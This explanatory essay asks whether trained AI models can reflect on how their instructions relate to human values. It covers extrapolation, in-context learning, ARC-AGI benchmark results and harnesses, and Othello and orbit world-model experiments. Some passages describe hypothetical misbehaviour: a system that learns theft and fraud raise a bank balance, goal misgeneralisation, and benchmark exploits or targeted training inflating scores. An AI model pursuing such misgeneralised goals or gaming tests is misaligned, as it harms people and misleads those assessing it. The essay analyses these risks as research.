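# Can machine-learned systems reflect on how their instructions relate to human values, and does it matter in new situations?

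## The claim and the terms it uses

Machine learning is a way of making computer programs without writing out the rules they follow. Engineers supply examples of the behaviour they want, and an automatic procedure adjusts the program until its outputs resemble the examples. Programs that read handwriting, recommend films and hold conversations are all made with some version of this method.

Some critics hold that machine learning has a built-in limit. In their view, a machine-learned system is only a function, fitted to data, that turns inputs into outputs. They say it cannot reflect on what its behaviour is for or how that behaviour relates to anything people value. They infer that the system will fail in situations unlike those in its data. The claim combines a description of what training produces, an account of what reflection is, and a prediction that experiments can test.

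### How training works

The simplest case is fitting a line. Suppose a program multiplies its input by an adjustable number, w, and there are two examples, an input of 1 with a desired output of 2 and an input of 2 with a desired output of 4. When w is 1, the outputs are 1 and 2, so they fall short by 1 and 2. A loss is a formula that turns such errors into a single score. One common loss, the mean squared error, averages the squares of the errors, here (1 + 4) / 2 = 2.5. Calculus gives the slope of the loss at this point as −5, so the loss falls as w rises. Raising w by a tenth of the slope's size, to 1.5, lowers the loss to 0.625. More steps bring w close to 2 and the loss close to zero. Adjustable numbers like w are called parameters, and this stepwise procedure is called gradient descent.

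A deep neural network, the kind of model behind most current AI, passes its input through many layers of multiplication and addition, with a simple non-linear rule between them, and may have billions of parameters. *A Surprising Development in the Study of Multi-layer Parameterized Graphical Function Approximators* (Davis, 2024), a programmer's deliberately deflating account, treats what these networks do as curve-fitting. A network that reads handwritten digits maps an array of pixels to a digit. A large language model maps a stretch of text to a prediction of the next token, which is a word or part of one. It writes by adding each new token to its input and predicting again.

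After training, a model's parameters normally don't change, so the model is a fixed function. Its behaviour can still vary a great deal with its input, which for a language model may include a correction from the user or the model's own earlier text. When a model adapts to a task from such material with no change to its parameters, researchers call this in-context learning.

The training distribution is the range of situations the examples come from, together with how often each occurs. A situation is out of distribution if the training distribution does not contain it or almost never produces it. The loss measures errors only on the examples. *How we solve problems we don’t fully understand* gives the example of a polynomial fitted to the path of an orbiting body. With enough terms, the curve comes close to the circle over the range of the data, but it fails very quickly outside that range.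 Yet fitted functions often do well on inputs outside their examples. Davis calls this the big empirical surprise of the 2010s, since one would expect a network with more parameters than examples to reproduce the examples and output nonsense elsewhere.

### Three senses of "instruction"

When people say that a model follows its instructions, they may mean its parameters, its training objective, or a written request or rule. The parameters direct its behaviour most literally, because together with the input they determine every output, or the probability of each output if the program picks at random. The training objective is the loss together with the examples it scores. It shaped the parameters but has no role after training. A written request or rule, such as "shorten this letter", reaches the model as part of its input.

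Davis points out that a line fitted by least squares does not contain a representation of squared error. Likewise, adjusting a network to reduce a loss does not by itself put a copy of the loss inside the network. Critics are therefore right that a trained model cannot simply look up its training objective. But this leaves open what else the model learned to represent from its training examples, and it has little bearing on written requests, which are in the model's input.

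The difficulty with a written request is that its words may not match the intended goal, meaning what the person who wrote it wanted. In *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?* (Quanta Magazine, 2022), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell recalls an old computer with a command called DWIM, for "Do What I Mean". If she typed it after an error, the computer would try to work out the command she had intended, and it succeeded surprisingly often. Nobody would say that computer was reflecting, so reflection must involve more than recovering an intention from faulty wording.

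### What reflection requires

*The Implementation of Procedurally Reflective Languages* (des Rivières, 1983) starts from a dictionary definition of reflection, the faculty by which "the mind has knowledge of itself and its operations". This self-knowledge is only part of what the critics say machines lack. *Reflection and Semantics in Lisp* (Smith, 1984) uses a broader sense, in which a reflecting agent reasons about its own thought processes, its behaviour and its situation in the world.

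Brian Cantwell Smith, the computer scientist who wrote that paper, explains the idea with a canoeist who capsizes in rapids and swims ashore to work out what went wrong. The canoeist needs a description of what he was doing just before the accident, rather than a general description of himself, which would be useless. His thinking must also be able to change how he paddles. Smith adds in his doctoral thesis, *Procedural Reflection in Programming Languages* (1982), that a paddler who smiles at the picture of an improved self and then capsizes in the same way has reflected to no purpose. The story also implies that the canoeist knows he was trying to get down the river upright and compares what he did with that aim.

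Reflection in the sense relevant to the claim therefore has four requirements: a system must represent its own behaviour, it must represent what that behaviour is for, it must compare the two, and the comparison must affect what it does. Consciousness is not required. A system might meet some of these requirements and not others, and computer science has had an exact example since Smith's thesis.

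### A program that inspects its own running

The example is 3-Lisp, Smith's dialect of Lisp, an older programming language in which programs have the same form as the data they work on. A second program, the interpreter, runs a Lisp program by reading it and carrying out each step. Ordinarily the running program has no access to the interpreter's state, but in 3-Lisp it does. 3-Lisp contains a description of its own interpreter, written in 3-Lisp, and Smith connected this description to the interpretation under way. At any point a program can call a special procedure that receives the environment, which records what each name currently stands for, and the continuation, which records what the program still has to do with the result of the current step. The procedure can read and alter both, then let the computation resume from the altered state.

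This special procedure also needs an interpreter, which a further procedure can inspect, and so on without limit. Wand and Friedman (1988) describe this as an infinite tower of interpreters, each running the one below it. Smith showed that a finite machine can still implement the tower.

The connection between description and running program has to work in both directions, a requirement Smith treats as central. Any general-purpose computer can simulate any other, including itself, but such a simulation can be perfectly accurate and still have no effect on how the computer runs. In his 1984 paper, Smith compares this kind of self-description to a drunk talking about the evils of drink without realising that the story applies to him. In 3-Lisp, by contrast, changing the description changes the computation.

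So a program can represent its own behaviour and use that representation to change it, and a programmer could easily add a comparison. But 3-Lisp has no representation of its own of what the behaviour is for in the outside world. Smith writes that when a Lisp interpreter evaluates the expression (+ 2 3) and returns 5, it does not know that the numeral 2 denotes the number two. When his home computer prints a friend's address on the west coast of Scotland, it does not know what or where Scotland is, and the reader supplies the connection between the word and the country. Smith declines to call 3-Lisp fully reflective because its expressions assert nothing. A programmer can set x to 3, or test whether x is 3, but cannot state that x is 3.

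Smith wrote that computational processes are "at least not yet" capable of meaning things without a human interpreter, but he did not conclude that they never could be. He took no position on whether they can think. Much later he returned to the question and distinguished reckoning from judgement. His thesis establishes the narrower point that a system can follow fixed rules and still examine and change its own operation. Smith also argued that this ability must be part of a language's core and cannot be added afterwards. That argument is about programming languages, though, and does not settle what training might produce in a neural network.

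### The argument in steps

Put in order, the critics' reasoning runs as follows.

1. A trained system is a fixed function from inputs to outputs.
2. Training makes that function fit its examples, so it constrains the function only on the training distribution.
3. Relating behaviour to things in the world, and to what people value, takes more than fit.
4. So the system cannot reflect on how its instructions relate to human values.
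5. So in a new situation it has nothing to correct itself by.

The best-known source for the early steps is *Human-Level Intelligence or Animal-Like Abilities?* by the computer scientist Adnan Darwiche (2017), which contrasts two ways of building AI. In the model-based approach, engineers represent knowledge about a domain and the program reasons with it. In the function-based approach, they fit a function directly from inputs, such as pixels, to the desired outputs. Darwiche illustrates the difference with a device in which someone blows air into a balloon, and the balloon lifts a lever. With enough measurements, one can fit a function that gives the lever's height for each amount of air. That function may be enough for some applications, but it does not capture the mechanism, so nobody can use it to explain why the lever moves as it does or to predict what would happen if somebody pinched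 the balloon.

Darwiche takes his argument about new situations from Judea Pearl, a leading theorist of causation, who compares a navigation system that reasons from a map with one that supplies only a list of left and right turns. When a roadblock makes the listed route useless, the system with the map can still find another. A list that covered every possible closure would be impossibly long. Darwiche made the same complaint about the translation software of 2017, which did well on familiar kinds of sentences but could fail badly on novel text.

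Darwiche does not go as far as the critics. He does not discuss whether a system can reflect on values, and he allows that functions might capture more abilities as data and computing power grow. He also says that every behaviour, intelligent or not, can be described as a function from what an agent senses to what it thinks or does. This weakens the argument's first step, because if being a function ruled out reflection, it would rule it out for people too. Calling the function "fixed" does not repair the argument. Smith ran 3-Lisp on a PDP-10, a computer that was not itself reflective, so a reflective system can run on an unreflective one. And because a language model's earlier text returns to it as input, a comparison it writes can in principle affect what it does next, although its parameters do not change. For a similar reason, Davis, who insists that networks are only function approximators,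 concedes that he cannot rule out a function approximator that implements an agent.

That means the argument depends mostly on the third step, that relating behaviour to the world and to values takes more than fitting examples. Mitchell defends something close to this. In a passage that the Santa Fe Institute quotes from her column, she writes that teaching machines ethical concepts first requires enabling them "to grasp humanlike concepts in the first place". Miles makes a related point in *Robert Miles's Shortform*. He writes that people revise their concepts when they meet a sufficiently strange situation, and that how they revise them depends on their values, which a dataset of purely factual questions leaves out. Sarah Constantin has made a related argument about whether a machine's goals can survive a change in its concepts. Whether training on examples can supply what these writers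 find missing is as much an empirical question as a philosophical one, since a network might develop something like Pearl's map because the map helps it fit the examples.

Remmelt Ellen, a writer on AI risk, comes close to the claim in forum comments from November 2022. He describes neural networks as function approximators selected for an assumed distribution of inputs, and he warns that their functioning shifts once inputs leave that distribution. These points match the first two steps. He adds that a piece of code "does not know how it got selected", but he does not argue there that a fitted function is unable to relate its instructions to human values. His main concern in these comments is that nobody can detect or control the effects of such systems on the wider world by inspecting their internals.

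Even if the first four steps are sound, the fifth needs its own argument. A thermostat does not reflect on why people want a room warm, yet it corrects the temperature in weather nobody foresaw because it has a sensor and a target. So a system can correct itself in some ways without reflecting. A system that cannot correct itself may also succeed in a new situation. The program that learned to double its input will give the right answer for 1,000, far outside its two examples, provided that doubling was the rule the engineers wanted. To get from "cannot reflect" to "will fail", a critic must also show that the fitted behaviour is wrong in the new situation and that no sensor, user or supervisor corrects it.

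### Two ways to fail

"Fail" has two meanings here that call for different evidence. In a new situation, a system can lose its competence, or it can stay competent but pursue a goal that matched the intended one only in training. Researchers call the second failure goal misgeneralisation. For example, a courier who knows the way to a customer's house only as a memorised series of turns gets lost when a road is closed. A second courier knows the whole town and has learned from months of deliveries to take this customer's parcels to the house with the green door. After the customer moves away, the second courier can still find a way round any closed road, but leaves the parcel at the old house. Until the move, "take it to the green door" and "take it to the customer" had called for the same actions.

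A system can also pursue the wrong goal competently because its objective was wrong from the start. Davis imagines a powerful system that learns which actions increase the money in a bank account and then searches for more of them. If it learns that theft and fraud raise the balance, it will steal and defraud more, even if the function inside it generalises exactly as its designers expected.

Darwiche's examples of the roadblock and the novel sentence are cases of lost competence, which a better map of the world should reduce. Such a map would not have helped the second courier, who already had one. The critics' point about values concerns that courier's kind of mistake, so evidence of how well or badly trained models handle unfamiliar inputs would neither answer it nor support it.

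## What a fitted function does with unfamiliar inputs

The mathematics of neural networks gives a reason to expect the kind of lost competence that Darwiche described. Many networks apply a rule called the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, between their multiplications and additions. It leaves a positive number alone and replaces a negative number with zero, so ReLU(z) = max(0, z). The output of a network that uses only this rule consists of straight pieces that meet at kinks, with no true curves.

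### Straight lines beyond the data

A network with four such units is enough to see how this works. Take the function

f(x) = 0.5 max(0, x) + max(0, x − 0.5) + 0.5 max(0, −x) + max(0, −x − 0.5),

which approximates y = x² for inputs between −1 and 1. When x lies between 0 and 0.5, only the first unit gives anything other than zero, and the output is 0.5x. Once x passes 0.5 the second unit switches on as well, and the output becomes 0.5x + (x − 0.5), or 1.5x − 0.5. The other two units do the same job on the negative side. Between −1 and 1 the output is never wrong by more than 0.0625.

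In general, the network computes f(x) = A_k x + b_k for every x in region k, where a region is the set of inputs that switch on the same units. In the region above 0.5, A_k is 1.5 and b_k is −0.5. For a network that takes images as input, x is a list of thousands of numbers, A_k is a table of multipliers, b_k is a list of constants, and the regions are flat-sided blocks in a space of many dimensions. In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, Freeborn (2026) accepts that such a network is literally a sophisticated curve fitter but argues that it can still understand parts of the world.

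The errors grow large outside the range of the data. The small network's last linear piece runs from 0.5 to infinity, so at x = 3 the output is 4, while the true value is 9. Adding units shortens the pieces and improves the fit between −1 and 1, but beyond that range it only brings the slope of the last piece closer to 2, the slope of x² at x = 1. The larger network then roughly follows the line 2x − 1, giving about 5 at x = 3 and about 19 at x = 10, where the true value is 100. More examples from the same range would not help much, because the fit there is already close to perfect.

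A network has finitely many regions, so its output must eventually become straight, though it could follow the right curve for some distance first. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) showed that networks usually don't follow the curve even that far. They proved that, for two-layer ReLU networks under idealised training conditions, the slope along any direction away from the origin approaches a constant, and the remaining difference shrinks in proportion to one over the distance. In their experiments with ordinary networks of various sizes, predictions became nearly perfect straight lines almost as soon as the inputs left the training range, and the networks failed outside that range on quadratic, cosine and square-root functions.

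The same work shows that if the true function is linear and the training examples extend in every direction from the origin, the network learns the function everywhere, including far from its examples. If the examples leave out some directions, for instance because one input was always positive, the network may extrapolate incorrectly even though the function is linear. Xu and colleagues connect this to training on photographs in which camels appear only in deserts. No example shows a camel on grass, so the training data don't constrain what the network does with that combination.

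The function built into a network also affects how it extrapolates. A ReLU network sets negative numbers to zero. Two-layer networks that squared numbers instead extrapolated quadratic functions well, but four-layer ones did not. Xu and colleagues also studied graph neural networks, which pass information along the links between points. These networks found shortest paths on graphs of sizes that were not in their training data, if the researchers had built the right non-linear step into the network's structure. So a network fails beyond its data when the way it continues its fit doesn't match the true pattern. A critic can fairly answer that the engineers supplied the match, and Xu and colleagues say that finding it takes knowledge of the domain or a long search through possible designs.

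### Drifting back to a default

An input can also leave the training distribution without having extreme values. A sketch of a dog, shown to a network trained on photographs, has pixel values in the usual range, but in a pattern that was absent from the training data. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) studied such inputs in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* and found that predictions tended to drift towards a single constant as inputs became less familiar. Many researchers had expected erratic and overconfident answers.

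That constant is close to the best answer a network could give if it had to ignore its input, meaning the fixed output with the lowest average loss on the training examples. For a classifier trained on equal numbers of the ten digits, that output is a probability of 10 per cent for each digit. The researchers trained networks on eight datasets of images and text, using three losses. To measure unfamiliarity, they trained a small separate model to distinguish the new inputs from the training inputs. The more easily this model could tell them apart, the closer the main network's predictions generally came to the constant.

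Kang and colleagues traced the drift to the network's layers. Training tunes each layer's multipliers to patterns common in the training data. An unfamiliar input matches those patterns less well, so its signal weakens from layer to layer until the constants that each layer adds dominate the output. In a trained network, those constants come close to the best single answer to give for every input. The pattern has exceptions, including adversarial inputs, which are deliberately altered to fool the network. Kang and colleagues do not claim to know exactly when the pattern holds.

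A network that drifts in this way is no longer competent, but it may fail safely. Kang and colleagues trained some networks to predict a reward of +1 for naming the right class, −4 for naming a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. Always naming the same class would lose points on average unless that class made up more than 80 per cent of the data, so the best fixed answer was to abstain. On unfamiliar images these networks therefore leaned towards abstaining, without representing why caution was appropriate. The engineers had considered that and chosen rewards that made the default cautious, but other rewards could have made it reckless.

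### Systems that no sample represents

A harder objection is that for some systems no sample could ever be good enough, as Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith (not the Smith of 3-Lisp) argue in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022). An engineer who has recorded ten thousand rolls of a die can closely predict the distribution of the next ten thousand, because the die stays the same. But languages, economies and minds acquire new kinds of parts, their parts interact in new ways, and their boundaries with their surroundings shift. A sample of such a system describes a distribution that later changes, and a larger sample only adds detail about the past. Landgrebe and Smith conclude that because the human mind is such a system, no computer can contain an adequate model of it.

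Landgrebe and Smith's premise is plausible, and a model whose parameters never change does go out of date. But people have also experienced only a sample of the past, and they often manage when the economy changes. Landgrebe and Smith could reply that people manage because they are complex systems. That would explain why nobody can copy a person in software, but software might still have another way to deal with change, such as reading about it and adjusting.

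*The Extrapolation Problem*, an online essay from the time of the language model GPT-3, denies that a fixed function can adjust to anything. It argues that more data only widens the range within which a network can fill gaps, and that no amount of data or computing power will take the network outside that range. One commenter objected that a big enough network can approximate any function. Others correctly replied that the theorem behind this claim covers only a bounded range of inputs. The first commenter then made the better point that extrapolation is itself a procedure, which takes in partial data and returns a guess about the rest, and that a network could learn this procedure.

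### How a fixed function can learn

The least-squares formula for fitting a line is such a procedure. For a line through the origin, it multiplies each example's input by its output, adds up the results, and divides by the sum of the squared inputs to get the slope. With the examples 1 → 2 and 2 → 4 from the line-fitting program, the slope is (2 + 8) / (1 + 4) = 2. With 1 → 3 and 2 → 6, it is (3 + 12) / 5 = 3, so the prediction for an input of 10 changes from 20 to 30. The formula is a fixed function of the examples and the new input together, but different examples can give a different function of the new input alone.

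In-context learning works the same way, except that the examples are in the prompt and a network takes the place of the formula. No one had yet shown that gradient descent could produce a network that does this well. In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022), Shivam Garg, Dimitris Tsipras, Percy Liang and Gregory Valiant tested whether it could, using transformers, the design behind large language models. They trained the transformers from scratch on numbers alone.

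1. They drew a random linear function of 20 inputs, which amounts to choosing 20 random weights.
2. They drew random inputs, computed the function's output for each, and set the pairs out in a row as a prompt.
3. They trained the transformer to predict each output from its input and the pairs before it.
4. They repeated this with a new random function for every prompt.

After training, Garg and colleagues froze the parameters and gave the transformer functions that were not in its training data. Its errors shrank as the prompt included more examples, and they nearly matched those of least squares, the best possible method for this task. The transformer could not have done this by looking up the nearest function from training, since even that function would usually have been far less accurate. Other transformers, which they trained on decision trees and small neural networks, matched or beat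 standard learning methods for those functions.

This undermines the step from "fixed function" to "unable to learn anything new", but it does not remove the dependence on training. Each function in the main test was new to the transformer, but all of them were linear, like every function it was trained on. The critics can therefore restate their objection by asking what happens when a whole family of problems is new.

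Reasoning at run time extends in-context learning. One pass through a network performs a limited amount of computation, which may be too little for a hard puzzle. A language model that writes out its reasoning runs another pass for each token, and each pass can use everything written so far. The model can propose a rule, check it against the examples, and try another if it fails. The text then holds intermediate results that no single pass could have produced.

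Some of the evidence that this matters comes from puzzles called ARC-AGI-1. The AI researcher François Chollet introduced them in 2019 to test how efficiently a system learns something new. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that language models without run-time reasoning still did badly on these puzzles in March 2026, despite years of growth in data and computing power. Language models first made clear progress with OpenAI's o1 and o3, which reason at length before they answer. These models also had further training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the added reasoning.

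Contestants in the foundation's public competitions used another method, called test-time training. A program briefly fine-tunes the model on the puzzle's examples before answering, so the model's parameters are no longer fixed. This method reached 53.5 per cent on the private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles in 2024.

### Puzzles built to be new

High scores on these puzzles are evidence of how a model handles novelty only if the puzzles were new to it. The foundation believes they were no longer new by 2026. Developers can have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them and train on millions of the solutions, until the training data cover nearly every kind of puzzle the test might contain. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, it supplied grids of integers and didn't mention ARC-AGI or colours, but the model's reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which matches the colour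 code of the ARC puzzles. *ARC-AGI-3* treats this as strong evidence that the model was trained on a good deal of ARC material.

The foundation's next test, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small games without instructions. Each turn, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, then presses one of a few keys or selects a cell. The player must work out what the controls do, how objects behave and what counts as winning. The games rely only on basic notions such as objects, symmetry, simple physics and the idea that some things pursue goals. They contain no words, numbers or recognisable pictures, and the designers tried to avoid resemblance to existing games. They published 25 games as a demonstration and kept 110 private, half for testing commercial models and half for the competition. The private games are harder and deliberately use different mechanics.

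Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept only those that at least two people completed at first sight. The statement that humans can solve all the games is based on this test, so it does not mean that a typical person can.

A model's score on each level is the human baseline number of actions divided by the number the model takes, squared. If the baseline is 10 actions and the model takes 20, it earns (10/20)², or 25 per cent. The squaring penalises a system that tries everything until something works, so a high score requires learning from few attempts. Later levels count for more than early ones.

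At the launch in March 2026, the best model, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 per cent on the private games that the foundation uses for commercial models. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.40 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 0.20 per cent. Six months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the same set under one testing arrangement and 99.9 per cent under another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The table gives its scores at each reasoning setting.

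| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

### Why the two scores differ

A harness is the program that passes each frame of the game to the model, passes each move back to the game, and controls how much of the history the model sees. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model keep only the visible notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness uses the memory features that the model's developer built. For Astra, it preserves hidden reasoning between turns and, when the conversation grows long, replaces older material with a condensed version (compaction).

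This makes such a difference because Astra learns about a game in context. Its parameters do not change while it plays, so it keeps what it has worked out only if that is included in its input at later turns. If a harness discards Astra's reasoning, Astra loses part of what it has learned.

OpenAI had made this complaint in July about an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. On the public games, keeping the reasoning and compacting the history raised the score from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent and used about a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester would score 48 per cent on those games. OpenAI has an interest in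 reporting the higher score, but ARC Prize later observed a similar gap with Astra in its own tests.

Both harnesses are reasonable to use. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models under identical conditions, and it thinks a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games that way. The Provider Adapter harness is closer to how people use the model in practice. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) treats even a change to the game's description or to the images an agent receives as creating a different test environment, and holds that comparisons between agents should keep these fixed. Many news reports did not keep the harness fixed. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the widely repeated comparison was between Astra's 99.9 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8, although only the second figure came from the Standard harness.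 TNW had made the same mistake. On the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent, which is still a very large increase.

A harness can also contain all or much of the solution. In early trials, the foundation hired researchers to build harnesses around three of the public games. With one harness, Opus 4.6 went from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game but stayed at 0 on another. The researchers had supplied strategies that suited only some games. Preserving a model's own reasoning, by contrast, adds no knowledge of any particular game.

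### How much the scores show

Astra's notes give some idea of how it learned. It developed a compact notation for object positions, the controls' effects and the steps of its plans, which it carried from turn to turn. With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels. In a separate trial where it could write and run code, it built a solver for a game with moving patrols and a program that checked its predictions against what then appeared on screen. ARC Prize had expected models to need more exploration than people even when they succeeded, and reports that it was wrong.

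It is less certain how unfamiliar the games were as a type. The private games differ from the public ones, but the format was already public, and a developer could have trained a model on thousands of imitations. The foundation calls this domain-specific overfitting and tries to exclude it from its official scores, but it cannot inspect a company's training data. Anthropic's Opus 5 made a large jump on the benchmark before Astra did. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic had not explained the gain, and suggests that targeted data and further training may have contributed. Such training would make the private games new cases of a familiar type, much like the unseen linear functions in the experiment by Garg and colleagues. It would not amount to memorising the answers, since each private game has its own rules.

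OTS's *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026), a press release from the winning side, reports that Yi-Chia Chen and the Austrian Fields Model Initiative scored 91.25 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 in the foundation's 2026 competition in December. ARC-AGI-2 is a harder version of the original grid puzzles. Their system used open-source AI and had no internet connection. The best entry a year earlier had scored 24 per cent, and this time four teams passed the 85 per cent needed for the main prize. Chen's team also came second in the ARC-AGI-3 contest, 1.4 percentage points behind the winner. Teams prepare their entries for a known type of puzzle, so these results are better evidence of learning new rules within that type than of handling a wholly unexpected situation.

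ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is a general intelligence. The games are small and deterministic, with fixed rules and a definite end, whereas Landgrebe and Smith's argument is about systems whose rules and parts keep changing. The results therefore do not refute that argument, but they do rule out the broader claim that a function fitted to data must lose its competence whenever the particular task is new.

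We can learn very little about a model's goals from these scores. The Standard prompt tells the model to win, and the game moves to the next level when it does, so the goal the designers intended and the goal the game rewards are almost always the same. Where they differ, the difference doesn't show in the score. The designers considered that a model might find an exploit and finish in 2 actions a level that takes people 20, so they capped the credit for any one level at slightly above the human standard. This limits how much an exploit can raise the average but still counts it as a success. A system with a misgeneralised goal, one that matched the intended goal only in training, could therefore earn a perfect score.

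## Whether a model's internal states stand for things in the world

To compare its behaviour with what people value, a system needs internal states that stand for things outside it, such as a person, an injury or a promise. The critics doubt that a function fitted to data can have such states. They question whether the model contains structure that matches the world, and whether that structure is about the world. These are separate questions, because cracks in a pavement might happen to match the street plan of Lisbon without being a map of it, and a map of Lisbon can match the city poorly and still be a map of it.

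Researchers call a system's internal structure a world model when it tracks how some part of the world works and the system can use it to predict what happens there. Grounding is whatever makes an internal state or a word stand for one particular thing. Experiments can show whether a network has a world model, but disputes about grounding are mostly philosophical.

### Reading a board position out of a network

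Board games suit the experiments because their world is small and anyone can calculate its true state. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) used Othello, in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour, so a single move can alter many squares. Nobody can tell which moves are legal without knowing where the discs are.

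Li and colleagues trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. Each game was a list of tokens naming the squares where the players had placed their discs, and the network had to predict the next one. It received no rules, no picture of a board and no information about which squares are neighbours. After training, its top prediction was an illegal move in 0.01 per cent of cases, compared with 93.29 per cent before training. To rule out memorisation, they excluded one of the four possible opening moves, which removed a quarter of all possible games, and trained another network on games with the other three. Its error rate was 0.02 per cent.

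They then used a probe to look for a representation of the board inside the network. A probe is a small, separate model that learns to predict a fact from the network's activations, the numbers that pass between the network's layers as it processes an input.

1. They ran Othello-GPT on many partial games and recorded its activations.
2. They calculated the true board at each point from the rules of the game.
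3. They trained the probe to predict from the activations whether each square was empty, black or white.
4. They tested the probe on positions that they had kept out of its training.

The probe got 1.7 per cent of squares wrong when it was applied to the seventh of the network's eight layers. A probe is itself a trained model, so it could in principle work out the board from information about the moves. To check this, Li and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on a network with random parameters, which also passes on some of that information. That probe got about 26 per cent of squares wrong, so the drop to 1.7 per cent came from what Othello-GPT had learned.

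A simpler probe, which could only add up activations with fixed weights, never got its error rate below 20 per cent. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that it failed because it was trained to label discs black or white, while the network encodes whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is. With the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", the simple probe works. A failed probe may therefore mean only that the researchers looked for the wrong variable.

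A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the network might not use it. To test this, Li and colleagues changed the activations until the probe's output matched a board with one disc flipped, but kept the network's input, the list of moves, the same. As Freeborn recounts, the network's predictions shifted to moves legal on the altered board, even when no legal game could have produced that board. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) compares the finding to discovering that someone who has been calling out legal moves in your game has a grid of two kinds of seeds showing the exact state of the board.

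The result holds across several networks. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) reports that seven language models trained on Othello all learned the board layout, with very similar internal features. Fitting examples can therefore produce something like Pearl's map, at least in a small, closed world, because tracking the board helps to predict the moves.

### A network that predicts orbits but not forces

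A world model should be useful for more than the tasks it was learned from, so Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether networks use one when they learn something new. Their main example comes from the history of astronomy. Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton's law of gravitation explained the ellipses and also applied to other problems.

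Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, each written as a sequence of planetary positions. The model predicted orbits in new solar systems almost perfectly. Its mean squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming the planets had not moved.

The researchers then fine-tuned the network to predict the force on each planet. According to Newton, this force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun and r is the distance between them. The researchers gave the network the true force at 1 per cent of the points on the orbits in our solar system, and its predictions for the other points were poor.

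In a larger test with 10,000 solar systems, the researchers used a program to search for the formula that best described the network's predictions. Five samples produced five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which does not include distance. As a control, they tried a very simple method that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities and estimated each force from the two most similar known cases. Its predictions led the program to Newton's law in all five samples. The examples were therefore sufficient for a learner that represented the planets by their true masses, positions and velocities.

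Vafa and colleagues ran a similar test on Othello. They randomly assigned a 0 or a 1 to each board position, fine-tuned a network on 100 examples, and repeated this with 100 sets of assignments. A network that learns in terms of boards should give the same output for two lists of moves that lead to the same board, and often different outputs for different boards. Scores range from 0 (uninformative) to 1 (perfect). A transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70 for treating the same board alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart, while one with no Othello training scored 0.71 and 0.84. The Othello-trained transformer tended to give the same output for different boards that allow the same next moves, as if it kept only as much of the position as it needed to predict legal moves.

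These findings are compatible with those of Li and colleagues. A representation can guide the task that produced it but have little influence on what the network learns next, because gradient descent will use any feature that reduces the new loss. The random labels also had nothing to do with Othello. When Vafa and colleagues tested the transformers on a natural property of the board, whether black or white had more discs, the one trained on Othello was right 95.6 per cent of the time and the untrained one 75.4 per cent. So the trained transformer had learned something it could reuse, though less than a full account of the board.

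In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trace part of the orbital failure to Vafa and colleagues' decision to cut each position coordinate into 7,000 bins and give each bin its own token. These tokens started out as unrelated random vectors, so the network had to learn from examples that bin 3,000 lies next to bin 3,001. It learned this only roughly, and a circular orbit appears in its vectors as a blurred cloud. Without accurate positions, the network cannot work out the distances it needs to calculate the force.

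Liu and colleagues trained new transformers on simpler orbits and gave them the coordinates as ordinary numbers. These networks represented different things depending on how many past positions they received. The table shows how well a linear probe could read two kinds of quantity from them, measured by R², where 1 is a perfect fit.

| Past positions supplied | Gravitational force | Shape of the ellipse |
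|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

The network learned Kepler's solution when given a long history and Newton's when given a short one. Kepler's gave more accurate long-range predictions, so a researcher who judged the networks by accuracy alone would choose it. The difference would matter in a new situation, such as after a collision that knocks a planet onto a different orbit. A network that fits an ellipse to the last 100 positions would probably mix the old orbit with the new one, whereas a network that uses only the last two could predict correctly again almost at once.

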